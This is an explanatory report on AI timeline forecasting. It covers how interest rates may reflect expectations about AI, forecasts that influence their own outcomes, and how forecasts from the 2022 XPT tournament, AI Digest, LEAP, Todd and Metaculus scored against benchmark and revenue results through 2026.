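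Investors seem to react to AI news, but it is hard to say what they conclude from it. In a simple version of the standard model, the average AI release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Thirty such reductions would take 1.5 points off expected growth, which is hard to believe when the economy normally grows at about 2%. Either other news raised expectations again between releases or the simple model is wrong.

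Several economists think the model is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also dispute that falling yields mean lower expected growth. They argue that AI growth would improve the government's finances, which makes its bonds safer and lets it pay less interest. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by contrast, found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

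Chow and colleagues had anticipated the objection about inequality. They replied that rich investors have the most influence on prices, and that growth of 30% a year couldn't happen without benefiting most people. In Maresca's model, how good news about AI affects interest rates depends on who trades bonds and who owns the shares. If such news can push rates in either direction, investors may expect rapid growth even when rates are low. Low rates are better evidence that investors don't expect extinction, because inequality would make no difference if everybody died.

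### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, because people building or regulating AI respond to it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a prediction of early AGI can attract money and talented researchers, which speeds up the work, while a prediction of late AGI can discourage investment. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The chip industry then used it as a plan, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so.

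A forecaster who expects to be influential should publish the number that will be right after people have reacted to it. Suppose that AGI would have a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 if nobody published a forecast, and that a forecast attracts extra investment, which raises that chance by a fifth of the published probability. If she publishes 30%, the true chance rises by 6 percentage points to 36%, so her forecast is too low. If she publishes 37.5%, the true chance rises by 7.5 points to 37.5%, which matches her forecast.

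A warning can instead make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose the chance is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast prompts regulation that lowers the chance by half the published figure. Publishing 60% then cuts the chance to 30%. The only accurate forecast is 40%, which lowers the chance by 20 points to 40%. A forecaster who wants governments to act may still prefer to publish 60%, and a poor score afterward would partly reflect how persuasive she was.

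Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead give dates that assume companies develop AI as fast as they can. This makes their claim about the technology clearer. But if companies or governments do slow AI down, anyone judging the forecast later will have to guess when AGI would have arrived without the slowdown, and the forecasters and their critics will probably guess differently.

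## Recent AI forecasts scored against results

Since 2022, several groups have published AI forecasts with numbers, dates and rules for judging them, and many of those dates have now passed. The forecasts covered measures such as test scores and revenue, but many of the people who made them also forecast AGI.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which people spent four months estimating risks to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that it had 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other risks. They stopped updating their answers on October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

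One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The median answers were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (about 30 answered) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Participants also forecast the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass four tests. It had to get through a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The typical superforecaster gave only a 5% chance of such a system before 2035, so this forecast would score badly if one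 appeared by then.

Superforecasters seemed more doubtful about AGI when the wording changed. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a later survey they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The survey's demanding definition (AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, or an equally profound change) may explain part of the difference. But 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070.

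By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the results on four AI questions:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from high school mathematics contests | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
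| QuALITY: reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the median AI expert expected the best MATH score in 2024 to be 80%. Barnett (2021) put a similar question to Metaculus users in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, and the correct answer turned out to be 94.8%. Superforecasters had at first given much lower answers than the experts, and were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%, at about the time that a model called Minerva reached 50%.

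Superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in a 2021 contest, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. They expected the best scores in June 2022 to be about 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50% and 68%. A year later, forecasters on the same platform expected MMLU to reach 72.5% by June 2023, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher who ran the contest, had expected even less progress on MATH in 2021 than the superforecasters did. His forecasts the next year were much closer, with the MATH result slightly below his median and the MMLU result somewhat above.

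The XPT forecasters were too cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about others. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Each group's median forecast was much more accurate than that of its typical member.

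The tournament's organizers had hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust, but they found practically no correlation between people's short-range accuracy and how much risk they saw by 2100. With so few questions, though, luck affects each person's score a lot, which could hide a moderate correlation. The comparison also concerned catastrophes rather than the date of AGI, so it is only indirect evidence about timelines.

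### Forecasts for 2025

A more enthusiastic group did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through social media and its newsletter to forecast the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
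|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
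| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The FrontierMath forecast was somewhat easier to make, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% by the time the survey updated its starting values.

The revenue forecast was the worst of the underestimates. Its starting value was out of date, since the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many forecasters also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even from the correct starting value, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

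People who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be due to chance. So neither this survey nor the XPT gives much reason to prefer one side's long-range forecast because of its short-range record.

### Early surprises in 2026

A forecast by LEAP's experts was among the quickest to be proved wrong. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

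The test had only 15 problems, so a few extra solutions can look like five years of progress in a few weeks. When the experts answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 later solved five. Each extra solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. The experts were also forecasting the best score on a set of problems that changes over time, so one lucky run on an easy set is enough to determine the outcome.

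On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. In February, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

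METR's range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the longest tasks in the test. Of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least once. METR then wrote harder tasks, and in November it put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The old and new tasks aren't strictly comparable, but if the 27-hour figure is about right, Cotra's January forecast was good and her March correction was too large.

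LEAP's spring survey had a similar problem with timing. Its panel forecast that the best model's 80% time horizon would be 3 to 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, three days before the survey closed, so most of the rise the panel expected by December had already happened.

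### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Some of his numbers, with one long-range LEAP forecast from Murphy and colleagues, are:

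| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Median LEAP expert | 75% by 2030 | As above |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Todd | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |
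| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more hopeful about FrontierMath than most of LEAP's panelists, yet he expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's forecasters had expected a year earlier. He says he erred partly because AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Expecting another two-point gain after the first would therefore badly underestimate the next score.

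His questions came mainly from an article he published in March 2025, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and from his own answers as a LEAP panelist. He judged that about three of the article's numbers were on track and three or four were too slow. For three of the five LEAP forecasts he scored, the result fell within the range he gave, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He didn't choose the questions at random, and an article about AGI by 2030 naturally concentrates on the measures that are rising fastest, so his results probably exaggerate how far forecasters underestimated AI in general.

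His verdict on company leaders has the least support, because he doesn't list and score their predictions. Instead, he offers a rule of thumb that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. If it usually took eighteen, their forecasts were too short by a factor of three.

Not every forecast was too slow. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach an annual rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he now thinks may be too high. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. People with long timelines got this right, but so did most people with short ones, so it is only weak evidence for long timelines over short ones.

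In June 2026, FrontierMath's owner corrected or removed 42% of the test's problems because they contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Before then, a correct answer to a faulty problem could have counted as wrong, so some of the rise from 40% to 94% may come from the corrections. People who forecast the score in 2025 also didn't know that these errors lowered the maximum possible score.

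### The Metaculus AGI questions

Metaculus users have been forecasting AGI itself since 2020, using criteria for deciding when it has arrived. The main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass several tests. According to The Decoder, these include a long conversation in which a person tries to expose the machine, tests of expertise in various fields, and a robotics test in which the system must assemble a model car from instructions. Assembling the car is much less than HLMI requires, since a robot could do it without being able to do a plumber's job.

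The median date has moved a long way. One of the figures below comes from a copy of the question that Longterm Wiki stored.

| When | Median date for general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| October 2022 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 2023 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Late 2024 | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
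| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Almost all of the change came within about a year, around the release of ChatGPT. Since then the forecast date has stayed between 2030 and 2033, and the expected wait has shrunk from about eight years to about four. If users had kept putting AGI eight years away, the date would now be around 2034. Users remain quite unsure, giving a 25% chance that AGI arrives before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it arrives after October 2036.

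When the XPT closed in October 2022, its superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060, 20 years later than Metaculus users expected general AI, even though the XPT's criteria were easier to meet. At least one of the two groups was badly wrong, but it may be some years before anyone knows which.

Metaculus also has an easier question, about a "weakly general" system, with no robotics test. In late 2024, the median forecast on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was October 14, 2026. By the second half of 2026, it had moved almost a year later, to September 2027, while AI repeatedly exceeded forecasts in mathematics and programming.

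The question's wording may explain some of the delay. A single system must pass every test, and someone has to develop, test and announce it. No company gains much by proving that its best model meets an old list of criteria. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests, and the same will be true of the harder question.

### From next year's scores to 2050

A forecast of AGI in 2050 depends on how fast AI is improving and how much improvement AGI requires. Recent results provide a lot of evidence about the rate of improvement but very little about how much is needed.

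Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought AGI was 28 units of progress away and expected one unit a year, so she predicted it for 2050. At the end of 2026, she finds that AI has gained three units a year, or 12 units in four years. At that pace the remaining 16 will take a little over five years, and her date moves to early 2032. But suppose she also notices from the scores how much they leave out, and now thinks the original distance was 100 units. The remaining 88 will then take about 29 years even at the faster pace, which moves her date to 2056.

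Some XPT questions asked about inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model, such as how quickly spending on AI training and the efficiency of algorithms would grow. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending to rise by 6% to 11% a year. Their answers about algorithms imply that efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, compared with a measured factor of about 3. They also expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million.

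Cotra's model gives a median of about 2080 when it uses some of the superforecasters' answers as inputs and the amount of computation AGI needs is left unchanged. Cotra's own median at the time was 2040. Those answers were wrong, so anyone who used them to reach 2080 should now choose a much earlier date. The same errors are almost no reason to revise a forecast of 2080 that was based on robots lacking a sense of touch.

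Superforecasters seem to have revised their views. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, their answers implied a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, about twice what the XPT's superforecasters had given for 2050, though the definitions of AGI differ. LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20.

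A long list of misses can make the case for revising a forecast look stronger than it is. Scores on MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose largely because companies learned to train models to reason through problems with checkable answers. A forecaster who didn't foresee that would have missed all four. If the errors on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, their average is only about as informative as 1.4 independent questions. A person's answers to the carbon capture and Olympiad questions together may be better evidence of their general judgment than their answers to ten questions about reasoning models.

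There is also a good case that benchmarks exaggerate general progress. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real AI research, a weakness shared by METR's time-horizon tasks. Companies also tune their models to well-known tests, and some people's whole job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other signs of progress, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If benchmarks usually improve faster than other signs of progress, a forecaster who underestimated them could still be right about when AGI will arrive, or even expect it too soon.

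Revenue is the strongest evidence on the other side, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. They have spent much more on AI than forecasters expected, including forecasters who thought HLMI was only a few years away. AI use at work has also grown faster than most people predicted. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion figure for the world's remote work, and revenue would have to double between seven and eight times to reach it. A forecaster can accept the revenue figures and still expect growth to slow, as Erdil did.

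Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The tournaments would be more useful for judging long timelines if they included more tasks that a computer can't grade and more tasks done by robots. Most forecasts with results so far are about software, where people with long and short timelines disagree least.

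The next large set of XPT questions, including one on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, closes in 2030. If he does, that will favor the AI experts' forecast of 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by 9 to 1, whereas if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' forecast by only 1.09 to 1.
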